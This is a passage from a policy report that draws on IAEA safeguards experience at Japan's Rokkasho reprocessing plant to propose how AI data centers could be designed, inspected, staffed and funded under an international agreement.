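According to Aomori Prefecture (2024), construction of the main plant was about 99 percent complete by July 2024, and the tests with spent fuel were about 96 percent complete. The tests let inspectors use their instruments on real material, but the plant has never run commercially, so the inspection system has not been tried at the full rate of 800 tonnes of fuel a year.

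Inspectors therefore do not yet know how often process monitoring will raise false alarms when the staff have a production target to meet, how well near-real-time accountancy will perform over a full year at commercial throughput, or how often the unattended equipment will fail. They also have not had to check the plant's contents every ten days, month after month, while fuel kept arriving. In 2009 Ehinger and Johnson wrote of the "anticipated success" of inspection at Rokkasho, but seventeen years later that success has not yet been demonstrated.

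The first years of operation will be an easier test than the one LASCAR considered. The 70 tonnes planned for the first half-year contain about 600 kg of plutonium. With a measurement error of 1 percent, or 6 kg, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 3.3 times that error, about 20 kg. The detectable loss rises to about 106 kg at 400 tonnes a year and would be twice that at full capacity. Good results in 2028 would be little evidence that inspection works in a plant running at more than ten times the yearly rate of Karlsruhe, let alone at full capacity.

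The long delay has also made some of the inspectors' earlier work less reliable. Japan Nuclear Fuel's *Progress toward Completion of the Reprocessing Plant* (2026) lists continuing work on protection against tornadoes, fires, flooding and severe accidents. The operator also has to connect new equipment to old. Inspectors recorded the pipes and shielding openings before the 2006 tests, and any of these changes could outdate part of that record. The IAEA will need to establish which changes affect the record before relying on it again.

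Before the plant is completed, the operator wants to start treating solutions and liquid waste left over from the tests, although the regulator's chairman said in July that this was unnecessary, according to FoE Japan. The treatment would move radioactive liquid through parts of the plant without adding new fuel, which could give inspectors some practice with their monitoring software. In September the review panel was still asking the operator to work out how the treatment would fit the rules.

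### What design information is for

Inspectors use design information to decide where and how to inspect. A drawing shows which tanks hold plutonium, where a pipe leaves the main route, and whether a camera could see that spot. Inspectors learn from the operator's procedures how long a tank needs mixing before a sample represents its contents. They can then plan their equipment and staff, and later check that the contractors built the plant as drawn.

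When the IAEA started work on Rokkasho, states were still allowed to wait until about six months before operation to send design information. LASCAR wanted the designs early enough to discuss what inspectors would need.

In 1992 the IAEA's board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Under the old rule, an undeclared, half-built plant was not necessarily a violation, because the state could say it meant to declare the plant later. Iran announced in 2007 that it would go back to the old rule, and in 2009 it disclosed a partly built enrichment plant at Fordow. The IAEA did not accept that Iran could change the rule on its own. An agreement on AI could use the same principle. If companies had to declare large data centers before construction, a satellite image of an undeclared building site would be evidence of a violation.

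#### Checking the plant against the drawings

Inspectors at Rokkasho could not check every feature relevant to their work, so they ranked the features by importance. They checked every feature in some categories and only a small random sample in others.

They treated the tanks the same way. To calibrate a tank, staff add known amounts of liquid and record the gauge reading after each addition, producing a table that converts later readings into volumes. The IAEA followed the calibration of every vessel it considered relevant to safeguards. For the less important vessels, it used the operator's calibration data. For the rest, inspectors recorded their own data while watching at least one complete filling, or three for the most important vessels. The work was slow. Staff often had to set up the measuring equipment inside cells that nobody could enter later, so future checks will have to add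 liquid from outside, sometimes through different pipes. Ehinger and Johnson recommend building permanent calibration equipment into new plants so that later checks can repeat the original conditions.

Piping can change after inspectors have checked it. Inspectors therefore traced and documented the critical pipes, then rechecked cells at random just before workers closed them permanently. At the IAEA's request, the European Commission's research center at Ispra in Italy developed a laser scanner that recorded the position of pipes and other structures in three dimensions, so that a second scan would reveal any change. But inspectors could not take the scanner back into cells that had since become contaminated, and they did not always manage to keep their earlier findings valid. Windows or cameras looking into important cells would have helped if the designers had included them.

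### Why early access changed so little

Rokkasho's operator shared preliminary designs very early. Inspectors could visit the site and plan their resources, but the designs hardly changed, and the inspectors mostly adapted to the plant. Johnson and Ehinger write that LASCAR's recommendations had "some impact" on the plant's design and operation and a much larger impact on the inspection approach.

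The operator's contracts made design changes very difficult, and the IAEA could not yet state its requirements because it had not settled how it would inspect the plant. The operator had little reason to reopen a contract before the IAEA made a request, and by the time the IAEA knew what it wanted, the work had moved on to later stages. The project also had five heads between 1991 and 2006, which probably made it harder for the agency to give consistent answers.

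Ehinger and Johnson expect some uncertainty at this stage and recommend closer discussion from the start. That is sensible but probably not enough, because discussion cannot change a signed contract unless the contract allows changes. The operator could have reserved space, money and a right to make changes for inspection before either side knew exactly how they would be used.

The plant is nearly thirty years late, which would have left time for many changes, though nobody could have planned on that in 1991. The changes the inspectors wanted were also fairly modest: permanent calibration equipment, a view into important cells, sampling from several tanks at once, clearly separate areas for waste, and fewer places where plutonium could collect unmeasured. A designer can include most of these in the drawings at moderate cost, but adding them after the plant has started would be very hard.

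### The input accountability tank

The input accountability tank was the one piece of equipment that everybody knew had to work, because it provides the first accurate measurement of plutonium in the plant. Before making and installing the real tank, the Japanese side built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to learn how it behaved and how well they could measure its contents.

The tank's level gauges give correct readings only if the air they push through their tubes escapes freely at a known depth. The builders had put sheaths around the tubes to hold them steady while the solution was being mixed. Before any spent fuel had entered the plant, commissioning showed that air was collecting under the sheaths and distorting the pressure readings. The IAEA asked for a change, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of time and money.

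A small error in this tank would have mattered. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the trapped air shifted the apparent level by 1 cm in a tank with 2 meters of liquid. That is an error of 0.5 percent, always in the same direction. At 8,000 kg of plutonium a year it would add up to

8,000 kg × 0.005 = 40 kg

or five significant quantities. If the flaw had gone unnoticed until the plant was running, radiation would have made the repair much harder, and inspectors might have accepted the error as part of the plant's normal behavior.

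Ehinger and Johnson do not explain why the trials with the copy missed the problem. They describe the sheaths as part of the "as-built" design, so the real tank may have differed from the copy in this detail. Alternatively, the copy may have had sheaths too, but the trials did not include a test that would have exposed the error. They still strongly recommend such copies and want the IAEA and the state to actively help verify the test results. A copy can reveal flaws early, but the finished equipment still needs to be tested while people can reach it.

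### The inspectors' data system

Inspectors at Rokkasho need software that collects readings from their instruments, laboratory results and the operator's declarations, compares them, and flags mismatches. The IAEA started its version, the integrated inspector information system, "much too late", according to Ehinger and Johnson.

By then the operator had its own way of preparing declarations. Software can compare the operator's declarations with the inspectors' measurements only if both describe the same event in the same terms. If the operator reports one daily total for a tank while the inspectors' gauges record six separate transfers, no program can identify which transfer is wrong. The declarations also had to include schedules and information about operations, so that the software could distinguish a planned transfer from a suspicious one. The IAEA's late start forced expensive changes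 to both the format of the declarations and the procedure for sending them.

Japan's inspectorate also had a data system. Johnson and Ehinger write that the three systems have to be integrated but independent, and that all three parties learned that designing them when the plant is almost finished is costly and frustrating. The results were also worse than they could have been. The work required no new science, and the parties could have agreed years earlier on what a declaration would contain, even while they were still arguing about instruments.

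### Drawings under two seals

Some of the drawings inspectors needed would have been valuable to a competitor or to a country that wanted to build its own plant. Ehinger and Johnson advise keeping such information to a minimum. Whatever inspectors do need should stay at the plant, in a controlled area under both an IAEA seal and a state seal.

With this arrangement, neither side can open the store without the other finding out. The IAEA knows that nobody has swapped the drawing since inspectors last used it, and the state knows that no copy has gone to Vienna. Inspectors can also avoid looking at some sensitive parts by watching how the equipment performs during tests or checking the pipes and structures around it.

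For a data center, the equivalent documents would include the network layout, security plans and perhaps details of unreleased chips. These change more often, so a drawing locked away in January may be out of date by June. The parties would need a routine for opening the store together and adding new versions without removing the old ones.

### How quickly data centers change

Rokkasho took 13 years from the start of construction to its first tests with spent fuel. Amazon's first seven buildings at New Carlisle took about 16 months, so under the IAEA's old six-month rule, inspectors would have heard about them about ten months after contractors began work.

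Even telling inspectors about a data center at the start of construction would be late, because the owner has probably ordered the transformers and settled the layout by then. Inspectors would not have time to work out requirements for each site after learning of it, so they would need a standard list that companies could give to their architects and suppliers before choosing the land.

The chips have a much shorter life than the buildings. Nvidia used to introduce a new generation about every two years and now aims for one a year. In 2025 Amazon cut the lifetime it assumes in its accounts for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Owners may keep old chips longer than that for less demanding work, but a site that replaced all of its 100,000 chips every five years would replace an average of 20,000 a year, probably in large batches.

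Chips also fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, 419 unexpected interruptions occurred in 54 days. Chip problems caused more than half of them, or roughly four a day. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 25 such faults a day. Some can be fixed with a restart, but inspectors should still expect parts to move in and out of the building regularly.

This turnover makes it hard to keep an inventory, but it also gives inspectors opportunities that they never had at Rokkasho, where nobody would replace the tanks in a sealed cell every five years. A data center's owner has to open the racks anyway, and can install better sensors or more secure chips at the same time. Designers should therefore worry most about the parts that outlast the chips, such as the halls, the main power supply and the cable routes.

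### One design for many sites

Reprocessing plants differ so much that the IAEA had to develop much of its approach specifically for Rokkasho. AI data centers have more in common. Many use the same racks of 72 Nvidia chips, and companies reuse their own building designs. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, for example, share a basic design. Inspectors could study one design thoroughly and then check how each new site differs from it.

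Using one inspection approach for all AI data centers would save a lot of work, but it could hardly cover every company. Google's and Amazon's chips have their own networks and software, and a site with several tenants needs different arrangements from a site with one. An approach for each major family of designs seems more realistic, with common rules for what operators declare.

A mistake in a standard design also affects every site that uses it. The sheaths at Rokkasho affected one plant, but a meter that misreads a certain kind of power supply could give the same false result in fifty buildings, and a company that discovered the error could exploit it in all of them. Inspectors should test their equipment on a complete row of racks before anyone copies the design, with one team secretly running undeclared work and another trying to find it. They should then repeat a shorter version of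 the test in each finished building, because the racks delivered there may differ from those tested first.

The format of the operator's log should also be settled early. At a minimum, each entry would probably have to identify the chips, the start and end times, the program, the data and where the operator stores copies of the work. AI companies already keep records of this kind for their own use, but in different formats. If they agreed on common fields now, inspectors could later write software that reads every company's logs, and no company would have to rebuild its records the way Rokkasho's operator had to change its declarations.

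### What to settle before fixing the layout

The table lists features that designers should decide on early and, for each one, the best available substitute at a site already running. It is a proposal based on experience at Rokkasho and on inspection methods that researchers have suggested for AI.

| Feature | In a new design | At a finished site |
|---|---|---|
| Cable routes | Bring all outside data cables in through two rooms, with space for monitoring devices | Trace every cable, seal unused entries and monitor the rest |
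| Sealed rooms | Reserve a room with its own power and cooling for the inspectors' computers and the operator's sealed records | Use a separate building or container next to the site |
| Metering points | Supply the AI racks through a few dedicated feeds, including those from backup generators | Clamp sensors around existing cables |
| Separation of work | Keep AI chips in their own halls, with their own power and network | Move other servers out when the owner next replaces equipment |
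| Movement of parts | Send all chips through one loading area with cameras | Put cameras at every door large enough for a server |

#### Cable routes

Designers can limit the number of places where data cables enter a data center, so that inspectors don't have to check a long list of openings like the list for a reprocessing plant's shielding. One entrance would be the easiest to watch, but a single accident there could cut off the whole site, so operators will want at least two.

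#### Sealed rooms

The size of the inspectors' room depends on how much work they want to rerun. To rerun 1 percent of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, at the same speed, they would need about 1,000 chips. Those fill 14 standard racks and draw at least 1.4 megawatts, so a converted office would not be enough. If inspectors only needed to store records and run a few small checks, a much smaller room would do. The parties should therefore settle the inspection method before the size of the room.

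#### Metering points

Power meters are easy to add later if the wiring is simple. They are much less useful if the same feed supplies AI chips, ordinary servers and cooling pumps, because inspectors have to estimate each share. A meter on the grid connection would also miss electricity from on-site generators.

The cooling system offers a second measurement. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and in a liquid-cooled rack most of that heat leaves in the coolant:

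heat removed = coolant flow × heat capacity × rise in temperature

If ten racks give off 1,000 kilowatts into water that warms by 10°C, the flow must be about 24 liters a second. An operator who secretly fed extra power to those racks would also have to hide the extra heat. Measuring heat this way would be less precise than using a good electricity meter, since some heat escapes into the air, but it would not depend on the same wires. Designers would only need to leave straight, accessible sections of pipe where inspectors can attach instruments.

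#### Separation of AI from other work

Rokkasho's inspectors wanted clearly separate areas for waste so that a transfer to the wrong place would stand out. Separate halls for AI chips would have a similar effect. Inspectors would have no reason to enter rooms that hold a bank's or a hospital's servers, and the operator could not attribute an unexpected rise in power use to other customers. Complete separation is impossible because AI chips need ordinary processors and storage beside them. Separate halls also give the operator somewhat less flexibility, and a cloud company that rents out the same hall for different purposes may resist them more than it would resist a few extra meters.

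### How much to build in before anyone knows the rules

Companies could reasonably object that nobody has told them what to build. No inspectorate for data centers exists, and the methods may change completely in a few years. If the IAEA could not state its requirements for Rokkasho after decades of inspecting nuclear plants, a new agency is unlikely to do better with data centers. Early requirements could also be wrong. Rokkasho, for example, ended up with more cameras than inspectors could comfortably use.

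This is a good argument against installing particular instruments now, but a weak one against spare cable ducts, a few accessible stretches of pipe or a sensible arrangement of power feeds, which would serve many inspection methods and help the operator with maintenance. A large room with its own megawatt supply is harder to justify without an agreement. An owner could leave space for it on the site plan and build it only if governments decide they want inspection.

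Contracts, which caused trouble for Rokkasho's operator, may be just as important as the layout. The owner of a new data center could include a clause that lets it add inspection equipment at an agreed price, and another that sets how long it may interrupt tenants' work. Without such clauses, the builder, the chip owner, the chip supplier or any of several tenants might refuse an inspector's request.

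### Sites that already exist

The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks already have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and their owners built them without international inspection in mind. They are easier to retrofit than Tokai was, because people can enter the halls, follow the cables and attach sensors. The main cost is lost chip time. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, stopping a site with 100,000 chips for a day costs $4.8 million. Owners would want to do this work during planned maintenance or when replacing chips.

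New sites will matter more and more. If the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, today's capacity would be only about a sixteenth of the total in three years, even if none of it were shut down. It might then seem reasonable to write good rules for new buildings and wait for the old ones to become irrelevant.

But old sites can still pose a risk after larger ones are built. The illustrative site with 100,000 chips needs only about three days for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and better algorithms will let the same chips produce more capable models. If new sites had strict inspection and old ones had none, a developer with something to hide would use the old ones. Until owners could rebuild the old sites, inspectors would need to visit them more often, or the sites would have to be restricted to uses such as running finished models, with deliberately slow connections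 between groups of chips.

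## Paying for and staffing inspection

LASCAR's members underestimated the money and technology that some measures would need, but Ehinger and Johnson do not say how much the members had expected to spend or what each measure cost. The IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator shared the cost of the IAEA's Rokkasho project. The support programs of the agency's member states also paid for a good deal of development work and equipment.

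### What inspection at Rokkasho costs

In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment expected the inspection equipment at Rokkasho to cost tens of millions of dollars, much of it for the on-site laboratory. In 2008 the International Panel on Fissile Materials designed a simpler inspection system for large plants in nuclear-weapon states. It estimated that the equipment and software would cost $15 million, about a fifth of the cost at Rokkasho, which implies about $75 million there. *Application of Safeguards Technologies to Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Suzuki, 2011) repeats the ratio, but it is a talk about the panel's work, so it is not an independent estimate.

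The panel measures yearly inspection effort in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector spends up to eight hours in a plant. A commercial reprocessing plant requires up to 1,000 person-days a year. The higher of the panel's two cost figures, about $10,000 per person-day, is the IAEA's yearly safeguards budget at the time, about $100 million, divided by its roughly 10,000 person-days a year.

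| Cost at Rokkasho | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software | About $75 million | Initial purchase, apparently with the on-site laboratory, but not installation |
| Yearly inspection at $2,000 a person-day | $2 million | Only the extra cost of each day, without overhead, equipment or training |
| Yearly inspection at $10,000 a person-day | $10 million | A proportional share of everything the IAEA spends on safeguards |

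The yearly figures cover only the IAEA's inspectors. Japan also has its own inspectors, including staff of the Nuclear Material Control Center, which it set up in 1972.

These sums are small compared with the plant's construction cost, which has reached 3.7 trillion yen, or about $25 billion, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025). The equipment cost about 0.3 percent of that, although the two figures date from different years.

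These costs were large for the IAEA. Its safeguards budget in 1994 was $68.6 million, and the Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate that inspecting the dozen or so plutonium plants of the 1990s could cost $50 million a year. The United States wanted to let the budget grow when the agency had to inspect new plants. Japan, Germany, Britain and France, the other four countries in LASCAR, were among those that refused. They had helped to design a more expensive kind of inspection but would not pay for it through the agency's regular budget. *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* still keeps to zero real growth.

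### Resident inspectors or unattended equipment

A thousand person-days of inspection a year is slightly less than the 1,095 (3 × 365) needed to keep one inspector at a plant on each of three daily shifts.

The IAEA also has a legal limit on routine inspection. For a plant that handles plutonium, the Office of Technology Assessment gives the yearly maximum as

person-days = 30 × √L

where L is essentially the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. For Tokai, with 1,000 kg a year, the limit is about 950 person-days. For Rokkasho, with 8,000 kg, it is about 2,680. The plutonium increases eightfold but the permitted effort less than threefold, so the IAEA could not have inspected Rokkasho just by sending eight times as many people. Even the permitted maximum would have taken more than a quarter of its inspection effort worldwide.

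Equipment can also be cheaper than inspectors. If $75 million worth of instruments lasts ten years, it costs $7.5 million a year before maintenance. Staffing one inspection post around the clock costs about $2.2 million a year at the lower price for a person-day and $11 million at the higher one. The instruments therefore save money if they replace four such posts at the lower price, or one at the higher price. Using the higher price overstates the saving because that price already includes some equipment.

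Sending inspectors to a site as remote as Rokkasho adds travel costs, and the distance also makes instrument breakdowns more serious. Ehinger and Johnson want instruments to report their own condition in enough detail that technicians at headquarters can guide an inspector through the repair.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials proposed replacing resident inspectors with visits at short notice. Three inspectors would come for five days, eight times a year, and five would come for ten days for the annual stocktaking. With 30 person-days for other work, the total is 200 person-days a year, or $400,000 at the lower price. The operator would have the added work of announcing its schedule in advance and reporting the flow of material continuously. Some gaps between visits would exceed a month. The panel accepted this because late detection matters less in a state that already has nuclear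 weapons.

### Keeping people who know the plant

In its final stage, the Rokkasho project had a team of about 35, drawn from several IAEA departments and the agency's laboratory near Vienna. The team included consultants, contractors, interns and experts whom the five LASCAR countries lent free of charge. The project had five heads, who stayed three years on average. Ehinger and Johnson write that constant changes in the agency's multinational staff make continuity difficult, and they advise states and operators to expect long negotiations.

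Expertise of this kind takes decades to build. *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, Cohen's interview with Johnson, describes Johnson's career, which began with 11 years at the American plutonium site at Hanford. Johnson became an IAEA inspector in 1982 and stayed with the agency for 25 years.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the chemical weapons treaty, limits its staff to seven years of service. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) attributes a loss of expertise to this limit. Under the same rule, anyone who joined the Rokkasho project in 1991 would have left by 1998, eight years before the first tests with spent fuel.

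### Taking money from the inspected

Ehinger and Johnson think the operator should bear the largest share of the cost. The operator at Rokkasho could probably afford to cooperate because electricity customers cover much of its spending. Suzuki explains that Japanese utilities must pay a yearly reprocessing fee whether or not the plant runs. A company that competes on price would have more reason to object to inspection equipment such as cameras.

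The inspected side has paid in other cases too. In 1993 the United States placed two tonnes of plutonium and ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards and paid for the inspections.

The danger depends on what the payer can influence. An operator has little leverage if it pays a fixed bill, but more if it can delay payment, choose the cheapest instrument or decide who works on the project. Rokkasho's operator lent the IAEA an expert, who joined the safeguards team in Vienna. Ehinger and Johnson valued this person's help with communication and do not suggest any misconduct. But someone in that position could learn which instruments the inspectors trusted least, so an agency would be wise to keep an operator's employees away from vulnerability tests and from decisions about suspicious results.

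Ehinger and Johnson recommend that a third party test every inspection system for vulnerabilities, so that each user can reach independent conclusions. The IAEA's rules for allocating inspections also provide some protection, because they make it harder for a generous donor to buy gentler treatment. The agency allocates inspections mainly by the type and amount of nuclear material and the size of the plants, and its statute forbids discrimination between members. This may be a poor use of scarce inspectors. In the mid-1990s the agency spent 46 percent of its safeguards budget on Germany, Japan and Canada, which few people suspected of cheating. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, later put Japan's share of inspection activities at 20 to 30 percent.

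Relying on contributions from all member states does not remove the problem. In the mid-1990s, the United States paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and it paid at least nine months late each year. The Soviet Union had paid about 13 percent, and its successor states could not keep up those payments.

### What inspecting a data center might cost

Research on verifying AI agreements describes the equipment needed in more detail than its cost. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that inspectors could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would need major investment in new devices and their installation.

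As a rough estimate, the 100,000 chips at the illustrative site would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. A cluster of 1,000 chips for rerunning 1 percent of the work would cost $30 million, and two inspectors on every shift would add about $22 million a year at the IAEA's higher price. In the first year, the cluster and inspectors together would cost less than 2 percent as much as the site's chips, excluding sensors, software and the research needed to develop them.

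At larger sites, a small share of the investment could pay for even more inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) projects that the largest training runs in 2030 could need a 5-gigawatt data center and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. One percent of $200 billion is $2 billion, more than twenty times the $92 million that the IAEA spent directly on safeguards worldwide in 2006.

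A delay could easily cost a data center's owner more than the inspectors would. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or nearly $10 million for each week of delay. If a new hall stood idle for a week because no inspector was free, the owner would lose about twice the combined yearly salaries of ten inspectors earning $500,000 each. Even owners who would rather have no inspectors therefore have a commercial reason to want a well-staffed inspectorate.

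### Specialists and the number of sites

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring a hundred of these engineers would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. The industry could afford that, but an international agency would find it hard to pay some staff many times more than their colleagues. Many of the best engineers would probably also prefer building models to checking logs.

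Most inspectors would not need expertise in AI engineering. Careful technicians could make the visits that Scher and Thiergart describe, to count chips and set up cameras. A small central team of AI engineers could examine logs from many sites and choose which work to rerun.

Even so, the number of sites is a problem. The table applies three patterns of nuclear inspection to the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks, assuming each inspector spends 100 days a year on site.

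| Pattern | Person-days per site | Person-days for 99 sites | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector on each of three shifts | 1,095 | 108,405 | 1,084 |
| Short-notice visits, as the panel proposed for reprocessing plants | 200 | 19,800 | 198 |
| As at an ordinary power reactor | 10 | 990 | 10 |

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Short-notice visits alone would take about twice as many person-days as the IAEA's worldwide total in 2008, and an agreement that covered smaller clusters would add many more sites.

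Rival states can station resident inspectors at each other's sites if there are few sites to watch. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, checking what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Thirty inspectors at each of 99 data centers would total almost 3,000. The researchers instead propose continuous remote monitoring, with routine visits to the largest sites and further inspections when the data look wrong or a state requests one.

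Remote monitoring still requires people to investigate the alarms. Daily accounts could produce roughly 1,800 false alarms a year. If each took two inspectors two days to investigate, the total would be 7,200 person-days a year. An agency short of staff would be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which would make it miss more violations.

Turnover would be a different problem than at Rokkasho, where inspectors needed to remember the plant's history for decades. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so an engineer who left a developer five years ago may know less that is useful than one who left last year. An agency could borrow engineers from companies for two years at a time, but they would be inspecting their employer or its competitors, and a rule against both might leave them almost no sites to inspect. They would be more useful designing tests and training permanent staff than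 visiting sites.

### Who might pay for AI inspection

Governments could pay for inspection, as they do for the IAEA. But the agency's budget has not kept pace with its work, and AI computing capacity is growing much faster than the plutonium industry ever did. Revenue from a levy on AI chips would grow with the amount of inspection work. A levy of 0.5 percent on a $30,000 chip would raise $150, so a site with 100,000 chips would contribute $15 million.

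Income from a levy on purchases would fall if companies stopped buying chips, even though existing sites would still need inspection. A yearly charge for each installed chip, similar to the fee that Japanese utilities pay for reprocessing, would provide steadier income. At $50 a chip, the same site would pay $5 million a year. Owners would have a reason to underreport their chips, but inspectors would be counting them anyway.

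The money should go into a common fund so that no company pays the inspectors who visit its own site. The agency would still depend on a few payers. American companies own most of the largest known data centers, and the US government could threaten to stop their payments during a dispute. A reserve large enough to cover a year's work would give the agency time to find other funding.

Countries with few data centers may want something in return for joining. Many developing states accepted nuclear inspection partly because the IAEA also offers technical help, and they press the agency to keep spending on that help roughly in line with spending on safeguards. In 1993 the IAEA spent $45 million on technical help, about two-thirds as much as on safeguards. For AI, the equivalent might be subsidized computing time. If inspection cost $200 million a year, help in the same proportion would add about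 $130 million.
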